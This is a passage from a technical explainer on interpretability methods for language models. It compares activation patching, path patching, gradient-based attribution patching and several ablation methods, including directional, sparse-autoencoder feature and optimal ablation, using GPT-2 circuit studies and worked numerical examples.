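Ablating one part at a time gives the same pattern as the second row. Restoring one part at a time reveals both parts of a redundant pair, so it is the better test when a researcher suspects redundancy, but it is worse than ablation at finding parts that work only together.

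Sufficiency also means less here than it may appear to, because a component can be sufficient by carrying a result that earlier components computed. In the "Nobel Peace" example, the neuron that produces "Prize" needs both "Peace" and the copy of "Nobel" that an earlier head supplies. If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize" because its saved activation already reflects both inputs. Restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. In the extreme case, restoring the entire residual stream after the last layer gives a score of 1 on every task but doesn't show where the computation happened.

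The result of restoring the head also depends on the corrupted prompt. If that prompt replaced only "Nobel" and kept "Peace", restoring the head would be enough to bring back "Prize".

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how the two directions differ. Write Y(r, m) for the logit difference when the component has its value from prompt m and the rest of the model runs on prompt r, with c for clean and k for corrupted. Then

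restoring effect = Y(k, c) − Y(k, k)

breaking effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, k)

The breaking effect minus the restoring effect is the interaction, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of everything else. If the interaction is zero, a researcher can patch in either direction and measure the same effect.

In GPT-2 small, patching to restore a behaviour can show a much larger effect than patching to break it. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is one of the name movers from the indirect-object task. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Inserting its corrupted output into a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, about a ninth as much, which ranked it twelfth.

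The disagreement is smaller when the two prompts are more alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each effect and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.996 for a subject-verb agreement task in which a single word changes between singular and plural. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and 0.509 when it contains three unrelated names. With three unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. Small changes to the prompt therefore make the result easier to interpret but narrow what it covers.

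### Early experiments on bias and facts

Vig and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment to language models in 2020, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method that splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. In a language model, the cause is a change to the prompt and the intermediate variable is a component's activation. On one set of sentences, Vig and colleagues found that the restoring and breaking effects of attention heads were about equal, and they assumed there were no interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues think this worked because replacing a single "she" with "he" barely changed the activations.

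Meng and colleagues applied patching to factual recall in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their version, causal tracing, corrupts a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", instead of using a second sentence. They then restored the clean outputs of several neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. Recovery of the correct answer was concentrated in early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and they proposed that the model recalls facts there.

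Zhang and Nanda tested how far this result depends on the noise. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts and corrupted each prompt by substituting the other's subject, for example "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but substitution did not. The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under substitution, depending on how many blocks they restored together. Restoring several blocks together also localised the effect more sharply than restoring single blocks and adding up their effects.

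They suspect that noise puts the model off distribution. Their evidence comes from the indirect-object task, where head 0.10 normally signals that a name has occurred before. The head seemed to reduce performance when they corrupted the prompt with noise, but not when they used substitution. Noise also largely removed the head's usual attention pattern, probably because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly. Results are also sensitive to the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore.

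The two corruptions also remove different information. Noise can destroy everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark, while substituting the Colosseum preserves that fact. A block that helps the model recognise landmarks in general could therefore score high under noise and low under substitution. This may account for part of the difference in peaks, but Zhang and Nanda didn't test it. They also don't claim that the noise results are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, substitution gave the more concentrated result.

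In the same experiments, restoring MLP blocks in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL had a large effect under either corruption. Zhang and Nanda disregard this because the first MLP block strongly influences the output of GPT-2 models whatever the task. Patching, like coarser interventions, therefore doesn't show whether a block has a specific role in one behaviour when nearly everything depends on that block. If such a block passes on the identity of every word, it will pass on the difference between any two prompts.

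Meng and colleagues edited facts by changing the weights of an MLP block, and used tracing to help justify where they made the edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit. This is strong evidence against treating a high patching score as proof that a fact is stored in a block's weights, but weaker evidence against tracing as a description of how information moves. Every later layer reads from the residual stream, so an edit at a different layer might write the new fact into the stream and override the old one.

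### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known result of patching is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Patching a head's output normally affects every later component, so it can't separate a head that writes the answer from one that helps another head find it. They solved this with path patching, which changes only what chosen receivers get from a chosen sender:

1. Run the model on an original prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and on a version with three unrelated names. Save the activations from both.
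2. Pick a sending head and one or more receivers. The receivers can be the final logits, or one of the inputs of a later head.
3. Compute what the receivers would get if the sender had its value from the second prompt and all the other heads kept their original values. The change can travel through the residual stream and MLP blocks but not through other attention heads.
4. Give the receivers this altered input, run everything after them as usual, and measure the logit difference.

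"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the output. Patching the direct paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the logits greatly reduces the logit difference, while patching those from 10.7 and 11.10 increases it. The paper then tests which heads influence the queries of the first three, which determine where those heads attend, and finds four more. Repeating the process leads back to heads that detect the repeated name.

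| Class | Number of heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
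| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

Attention patterns and weights support these roles. The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. Wang and colleagues also used the weights to calculate what a name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

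The 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the researchers included each head only at the token positions where it contributes to the circuit, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs. When they replaced the output of all the remaining pairs with its average over prompts with unrelated names, the mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. They left all the MLP blocks running.

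Path patching supported a much narrower claim than removing layers could have, because it identified which heads matter and what each one receives and passes on. Wang and colleagues used this to predict that repeating both names would cause errors if the model finds the answer by selecting the name that hasn't been repeated. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the second mention of John, the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

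The figure of 87% overstates how complete the circuit is. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of 0.1 in logit difference instead of 0.46, but it lacks heads that take over when others fail. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They therefore also tested whether the circuit and the full model react alike when both lose the same heads. The two reacted alike when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left them as much as 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

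Vaidyanathan and colleagues found another sign that the heads outside the circuit affect the output. They replaced heads' outputs at every position with their values on a prompt with unrelated names. Replacing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's 26 heads had already been replaced. As a result, replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.8 from replacing the 26 alone. The 118 heads seem to help when the circuit is intact and hurt when it has been replaced, so no single number can describe their importance.

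The direction of patching and the choice of second prompt would also have changed which heads the researchers found. When the second prompt uses unrelated names, ranking heads by their breaking effect puts all nine heads that detect repetition in the top 26. Ranking them by their restoring effect leaves out eight of the nine, because restoring one of these heads does little unless the others it works with are also restored. If the second prompt instead swaps the two names, ranking by breaking effect misses all four induction heads, because both prompts then contain a repeated name and there is less of a difference for those heads to carry.

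Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the circuit by patching whole heads, without path patching. They corrupted the second mention of the subject and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results when they measured the probability of the right name.

| Class | Heads detected with substitution | Heads detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
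| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Every head they detected belonged to the circuit, so the main problem was missed heads. Substitution found both negative name movers when logit difference was the measure. Probability can miss components that hurt performance, because a probability near zero has little room to fall. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. Both pairs of researchers therefore recommend logit difference, although it has the weakness described earlier when a patch damages the model.

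### Estimating patches from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but much less so for its 36,864 neurons, and the cost grows with the model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch from a single backward pass. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write M for the score the researcher measures, a for the component's current activation and δ for the change the patch would make. The true effect and its estimate are

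true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the score changes as the activation starts to move. The estimate assumes this rate stays constant up to the patched value.

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from a gradient, so it can miss an important component entirely when the effect isn't linear. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, a − 1), and the patch would change a from 0 to 3. The neuron's output would rise from 0 to 2. But at a = 0 a small change in a has no effect on the output, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero. Zhang and Wang credit earlier work by Kramár and colleagues with identifying this problem and a second one, cancellation. If a component raises the score along one route and lowers it along another, the two estimates can nearly cancel, and a modest error in either can hide the component.

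Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the response of the later network. To a second approximation, the error is

error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost useless for predicting it, with a correlation of 0.04 between the two. Correcting estimates with that local curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

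One proposal is to divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate. If the estimate is 0.2 and the second-order term is 0.3, the ratio is 1.5, and the estimate could easily have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. Adding the second-order term takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass, and researchers can limit it to components with a high ratio. A version that divides the patch into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. The single-step correction would still fail for the neuron in the earlier example, because the second derivative at a = 0 is also zero. Dividing the change into steps would help, since some steps would start from points where the neuron is on.

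Missed components matter more in practice than overrated ones, because researchers usually use gradients to choose a shortlist and then patch only the shortlisted components exactly. The exact patch will show which components the gradient overrated, but researchers don't check the ones left off the list.

### Patched states can be abnormal too

One argument for patching over zero ablation is that it inserts a value the model actually produces, though on another prompt. That value may form a new combination with the run's other activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context.

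Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching activations one coordinate at a time can produce states the model would not normally produce. Suppose the model's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They prove that enough patches of this kind will produce abnormal states for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

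An abnormal state is harmless if whatever is unusual about it does not affect later layers, but it is more serious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes to an input changed the answer from B to A, as intended. For one kind of input, however, the change came entirely from a unit that stays off for every natural A and B. A researcher could therefore mistake the patch's success for evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

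Researchers have measured shifts away from normal activations in real models for three methods, all of which alter or reconstruct an activation instead of copying a component's whole output from another run. These shifts are common with those methods, but the results don't establish how common they are with ordinary patches of heads and MLP blocks.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Turning them off showed exactly which successful interventions had depended on them. Two common measures of how far a patched activation lies from normal ones did not help identify these cases. On a task about gendered pronouns, the measures did worse than chance because interventions that succeeded through an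 artificial pathway tended to look more normal than genuine successes.

Liu and Chen's own test limits each MLP neuron downstream of the patch to the range of values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. They applied it to unmodified models on three tasks, including the indirect-object task, and to patches that replaced the entire residual stream at one token. Across all 11 combinations of model and task, no successful patch of this kind relied on abnormal neuron values for more than a typical margin between the two answers. Some patches along a direction chosen by an optimiser gave less reassuring results.

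The test's main limit is that it rarely detects abnormal combinations of individually normal activations. When Liu and Chen tried it on models with artificial pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in which individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination was abnormal. Mixing activations from two prompts seems at least as likely to produce unusual combinations as unusual single values. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss an abnormal pathway that runs through attention. Whole-activation patches have therefore passed a useful check, but that check does not rule out the most plausible kind of failure.

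### What both prompts have in common

Patching isolates a piece of information by using two prompts that differ in it, so it can't find components that write the same thing on both prompts. Replacing one value with an identical one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but not components that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, even if the model could not answer without them.

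A low score therefore doesn't mean that a component is unnecessary. In the made-up block, A, B and C all disappear without the offset, but the offset is the same for every sentence, so patching between two sentences can't reveal this dependence. Ablating the offset would reveal it.

A high patching score doesn't show that a component is specific to one behaviour. Suppose two sentences about cooking differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and patching a block between them leaves the model's preference for cooking words unchanged. The block may still affect topic, because the patch replaced its activation with one from another sentence about cooking. To test specificity, a researcher has to patch the same component between prompts that differ in other ways, such as topic, language or task, and check whether the output changes. An experiment on a single pair supports a claim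 only about the difference between its two prompts.

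## Targeted ablation and the choice of replacement value

Ablation can reveal shared dependencies that patching misses, but removing a whole block removes too much. A researcher can make an ablation more precise by removing a smaller part or by choosing a replacement value that causes less unintended damage.

### Removing one direction

Directional ablation subtracts an activation's projection on a vector d of length one, giving v′ = v − (v·d)d. The result has nothing left along d, because v′·d = v·d − (v·d)(d·d) = 0. A more general version sets the projection to a chosen value c:

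v′ = v + (c − v·d)d

Setting c = 0 gives ordinary directional ablation. Setting c to the average projection over a reference set gives mean ablation along that direction, and taking c from another prompt gives activation patching along it.

In the made-up block from the earlier example, removing the direction for grammatical number changes the output from (3, 1, 1) to (3, 0, 1). The table compares this result with those of the other interventions on the same sentence, which is about cooking and has a plural subject.

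| Intervention on the block | A (plural verb) | B (cooking words) | C (every text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Zero ablation of the block | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation of the block | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Patch from a sentence with a singular subject | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Removal of the number direction | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Directional ablation removes A without affecting the other two preferences, and it doesn't require a second sentence. The result still depends on the replacement value c. Setting the projection on the offset direction to 0 would remove all three preferences, while setting it to its average of 3 would change nothing.

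This result depends on the directions being at right angles. Suppose instead that the number and topic directions have a cosine of 0.3, both remain at right angles to the offset, and later layers read each property from the projection on its direction. With s = t = 1, the projection on the topic direction is 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so B starts at 2.6. The projection on the number direction is also 1.3. Removing it reduces the topic projection by 1.3 × 0.3 = 0.39 to 0.91, so B falls to 1.82. Removing only the correctly identified number direction therefore weakens an unrelated preference by 30%.

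Averaging over sentences can hide this side effect. If the subject is singular, B starts at 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 and rises to 1.82 after the ablation. Over an equal mix of singular and plural sentences about cooking, the mean of B falls by only 9%, from 2.0 to 1.82, even though B changes by 30% on every sentence.

### Erasing a concept

In practice, researchers don't know the direction in advance. In one common form of concept erasure, they train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as part of speech from the activations, and then remove the directions that the probe uses. A second probe can often still predict the property from other directions, so they repeat the two steps until a new probe does no better than guessing.

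In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the properties that a probe can read. They erased grammatical properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and measured how well it could still predict words. How accurately a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much erasing that property hurt prediction. A model can carry information that it doesn't use for a task, so showing that it uses a property requires an intervention.

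Each round of erasure removes more directions, so a targeted ablation can become a large one. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions as a control, which accounts for the number of dimensions removed but not for correlated properties. If plural subjects were more common in texts about cooking than in texts about sport, a probe trained to read grammatical number would learn to use topic too, and erasing "number" would remove some of both. This kind of erasure also guarantees only that a linear probe fails. Later layers aren't linear, so they might still recover the property.

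### Removing a learned feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once:

h = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + e

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is how strongly the feature is active, and e is the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. Zero-ablating feature j means subtracting zⱼdⱼ and leaving everything else, including e, unchanged.

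This isn't the same as removing the direction dⱼ, because the projection on dⱼ also contains contributions from features that overlap with it. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, subtracting only the number feature leaves the topic feature intact. B then falls from 2.6 to 2, which is the topic feature's own contribution. A falls from 2.6 only to 0.6, because the topic feature still projects on the number direction. Feature ablation removes one cause of the activation, while directional ablation removes everything that later layers could read along that direction. The right choice depends on whether the claim is about the feature or the direction.

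The researcher has to choose which of the autoencoder's thousands of features to ablate, usually by looking for features whose activity varies with the behaviour across many prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well this predicts the effect of an ablation. In one example, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They zeroed two features that a statistical method had ranked first and 23rd by their association with the answer. Zeroing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Zeroing the first hardly changed the probability, even though it altered the activation four times as much.

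Guo and colleagues picked this example after the main analysis to illustrate their point, but their overall results agree with it. They compared two ways of predicting whether an ablation would raise or lower the answer's score, in four combinations of model and autoencoder. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from the gradient, the method behind attribution patching, had the right sign for 91–97%, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe's figures are probably below 50% partly because it read only the last token of the prompt. It predicts no change for any feature that is active only on earlier tokens, which can't match the sign of a real effect.

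A more general problem is that observed associations don't determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the second is 0 on every prompt in the sample. The functions F(a₁, a₂) = a₁ and G(a₁, a₂) = a₁ + 5a₂ then give identical outputs on all the data, but raising a₂ by 1 leaves F unchanged and raises G by 5. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this and show that it applies to their own data. They compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activations in a group varied along at most ten dimensions. When they pushed an activation along a feature's direction, nearly all of the change typically lay outside those dimensions.

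A failed feature ablation may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong feature. Using gradients to choose is better, but it finds features that strongly affect one answer, and these may also affect other behaviours.

### Cutting a single connection

Ablating a connection changes the sender's contribution to the residual stream only in the input to one later component, the receiver. If the residual stream is x, the sender's output is a and the replacement is a\*, the receiver gets x − a + a\* and every other component still gets x. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, so the change can be limited to one of these. If head 8.6 passes a signal to head 9.9 and also does something else, ablating only this connection can test the signal's effect without disturbing the other function.

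Li and Janson used connection ablation to search for circuits in GPT-2 small. There are far too many sets of connections to test them all, so they let connections be partly cut, giving the receiver

αa + (1 − α)a\*

where α = 1 keeps the connection and α = 0 cuts it. They sampled values of α at random, used gradients to estimate how much the loss depended on each connection, and gradually settled which ones to keep. For the indirect-object task, they found a circuit of 385 connections. With all the others cut, the model's predictions differed from those of the intact model by 0.220 in KL divergence, which measures the distance between two probability distributions and is 0 if they are identical. The replacement values came from similar sentences with unrelated names. The best circuit of comparable accuracy from an earlier method, which considers one connection at a time, needed about twice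 as many connections.

This experiment tests whether 385 connections are sufficient for the task, but not whether each one is necessary or whether other tasks use them too.

### Zeros, averages and other values

Even a narrowly targeted ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice of value can reverse which of two heads looks more important. Suppose head P always writes a value close to 4, like the nearly constant neuron described earlier, while head Q writes +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. If later layers are equally sensitive to both heads, P looks more important under zero ablation, but Q does under mean ablation.

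Li and Janson measured how much the replacement value matters in GPT-2 small. For each ablation method, they ranked the heads and MLP blocks by how much ablating each one damaged performance on the indirect-object task. They then compared that ranking with the one from patching in values from a matching sentence with unrelated names. The rank correlation was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation, but only 0.590 for zero ablation. A researcher who studies the top few components from zero ablation could easily pick different ones from a researcher who patches.

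In other settings, zero and mean ablation hardly differ. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) chose half of a model's attention neurons at random and replaced each neuron's value with zero, its mean, or the value it takes most often, which they call peak ablation. These neurons are the coordinates of each head's output before the head's final matrix, and most have values distributed symmetrically around zero. The table shows how often the top prediction was right for two language models and an image classifier.

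| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Value from a random input | 26.1% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

For most of these neurons, zero, the mean and the most common value are nearly the same number, so the first three methods do similar damage. In RoBERTa and ViT, the differences between them are within the variation between random draws. The most common value has a small advantage in Mistral, presumably because a minority of neurons have activations that aren't centred on zero or have two peaks.

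Resampling did by far the most damage in the language models, whereas in Li and Janson's experiment zero ablation typically did more damage than resampling. The source of the resampled values probably explains much of the difference. Li and Janson took them from other sentences of the same task, while Pochinkov and colleagues took the values in the table from strings of random tokens or from random pixels. In the language models, the inserted activations fit neither the prompt nor any normal text. "Resample ablation" can mean either procedure, so a damage figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher states where the values came from.

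### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson use the name optimal ablation for the method mentioned earlier, which replaces a part with whichever constant does the least damage. For a part A of a model M, with M_A(x, a) for the model's output when A has the value a, they choose the constant

a\* = arg min over a of E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where the average is over the prompts X of the task and L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's.

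A small example shows why this can differ from all three common choices. Suppose an activation is +1 on 70% of prompts and −1 on the other 30%. Replacing it with a value of the wrong sign adds 1 to the loss. Replacing it with a value between −0.5 and 0.5, which never occurs on ordinary inputs, makes later layers malfunction and adds 2 to the loss.

| Replacement | Value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
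| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 2 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 at random | 0.42 |
| Optimal | +1 | 0.3 |

The resampled value has the wrong sign with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The constant +1 is wrong on 30% of prompts, and no prompt-independent replacement can do better. Losing the information therefore accounts for a loss of 0.3, and the rest of the loss under the other methods comes from inserting false or abnormal values.

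For the general proof, let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is the constant a. If the replacement is a random value that doesn't depend on the prompt, its expected loss is the average of g over the values it can take. That average can't be lower than the minimum of g, which is g(a\*), so no such replacement has a lower expected loss than a\*.

There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For single components, optimal ablation's ranking was the closest to patching's, with a correlation of 0.907.

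The ablation method also makes a large difference to circuits. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit for the indirect-object task under optimal ablation had 88% less loss than the best under resample ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation, and 32% less than under patching from sentences with unrelated names. Li and Janson also tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, a search could reduce its loss by only 29% without making it larger, while under the other methods the search found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss. They take this as evidence that the hand-found circuit contains the important parts, and that its loss is higher under the other methods because they feed it abnormal values from outside the circuit.

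That may be right, but trained constants could also make a circuit look more complete than it is. Although a constant can't carry information about a particular prompt, it can carry whatever all the task's prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. If a component outside the circuit normally provides this information, the constant will replace it, and the circuit will look sufficient without that component. Mean ablation over the same prompts has a similar weakness, but the problem is greater with optimal ablation because it trains the constants to improve the circuit's performance. The remedy for both is to state that the result holds only given the task's general context.

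Optimal constants can also sharpen causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of a factual prompt and then restores parts of the model. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with trained constants instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas under noise no five attention layers at that position recovered more than 20.2%. For layers around 15–23, the average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise. The constants therefore separated important layers from unimportant ones much more clearly. One likely reason is that noise leaves part of the subject readable. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while the constants lowered it to 8.7%.

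### Why a researcher might still use zero

These results count against zero ablation as a measure of how much information a part carries. But because zero ablation removes the part's output entirely, it can test whether the model works without any contribution from that part. Mean ablation can't, because it keeps whatever the part writes on every prompt in the reference set. For example, heads that support step-by-step reasoning might write much the same signal throughout a long solution. Averaging over such solutions would preserve most of that signal, so mean ablation could make necessary heads look dispensable.

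It is hard to tell this kind of necessity from general damage, as experiments on reasoning heads show. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared models before and after training on step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, looking for attention heads that belong to the trained model's circuit for a task but not to the original model's. They zeroed about 5 to 10 of these reasoning heads. For comparison, they also zeroed heads that belong only to the original model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA.

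| Model and heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, reasoning heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, original model's heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, TriviaQA heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, reasoning heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, original model's heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
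| 7B, TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered every score, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that the heads are important for reasoning. This evidence is weak, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem, and the model's answers are sampled with some randomness. On GPQA and AMC, zeroing the original model's heads lowered scores more than zeroing the reasoning heads did. In the larger model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised three of the four scores, and Park and colleagues conclude that not all the heads that emerge in training matter for reasoning.

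Ablating the TriviaQA heads in the smaller model gives a row of zeros, the largest effect in the table, but this is poor evidence that those heads do mathematics. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 0 has probably stopped producing answers that can be marked. Either the heads supply something that every long answer needs, or removing them puts later layers into an abnormal state. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help to decide between these explanations. If the model still failed, it would need information from the heads that varies from prompt to prompt, and if it recovered, a constant would be enough. Zero ablation is therefore most useful alongside mean ablation, since the difference between their results shows how much depends on the heads' average output.

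### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

A narrow target and a realistic replacement value can still mislead when the researcher searches for the direction by its effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that has three hidden units and simply copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

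The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit is causally disconnected because it also holds the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant because it would affect the output if it were active, but it is always 0.

The direction d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected and dormant units. Patching along d from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the input-5 run, as if d carried the input to the output, but h₃ still has its old value of 1. The patch activated the dormant unit using the difference between the two runs in the disconnected unit.

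Directional ablation has the same problem. Removing d from (x, 0, x) gives (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0, so the direction looks necessary even though the network doesn't use it. Ablating the first two units together removes more, but here it gives the right answer, because the result is (0, 0, x) and the output stays at x.

This can easily happen in an MLP block. In GPT-2 small, each block maps 3,072 neurons to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity don't affect anything later in the model. Some of these disconnected directions will vary with the property under study. The block can also write to dormant directions, which are directions of the stream that it doesn't normally change.

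Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass the position of the repeated name to the name movers. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers but contributes little. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the output as desired. They applied it to this MLP block and to the residual stream after layer 8, patching between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. A drop of more than 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

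| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Wrong name ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the block's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block slightly helped the model, yet patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues dropped the disconnected part of the direction. The disconnected part can't affect the output by itself, so it contributed only by activating the other part. They also found that after the patch, the block wrote a strong signal about name order to the residual stream, whereas it normally writes a weak one with the opposite sign.

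The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it had a large effect, as did patching the whole stream, and it still changed the logit difference by 127.5% after the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part. They conclude that the method can find real variables, but that changing the output isn't enough to show it has found one. They consider the stream less prone to the problem than the inside of an MLP block.

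Dormant pathways may also explain why, in the previous section, tracing failed to predict the best layer for editing a fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple change to the block's weights, of the kind researchers use to edit facts. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway in a block that never stored the fact.

### Whether it is an illusion

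Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that it is "a simple fact about the geometry of representations" that a faithful direction will often also have a disconnected part, because activations naturally vary along directions that later weights partly ignore.

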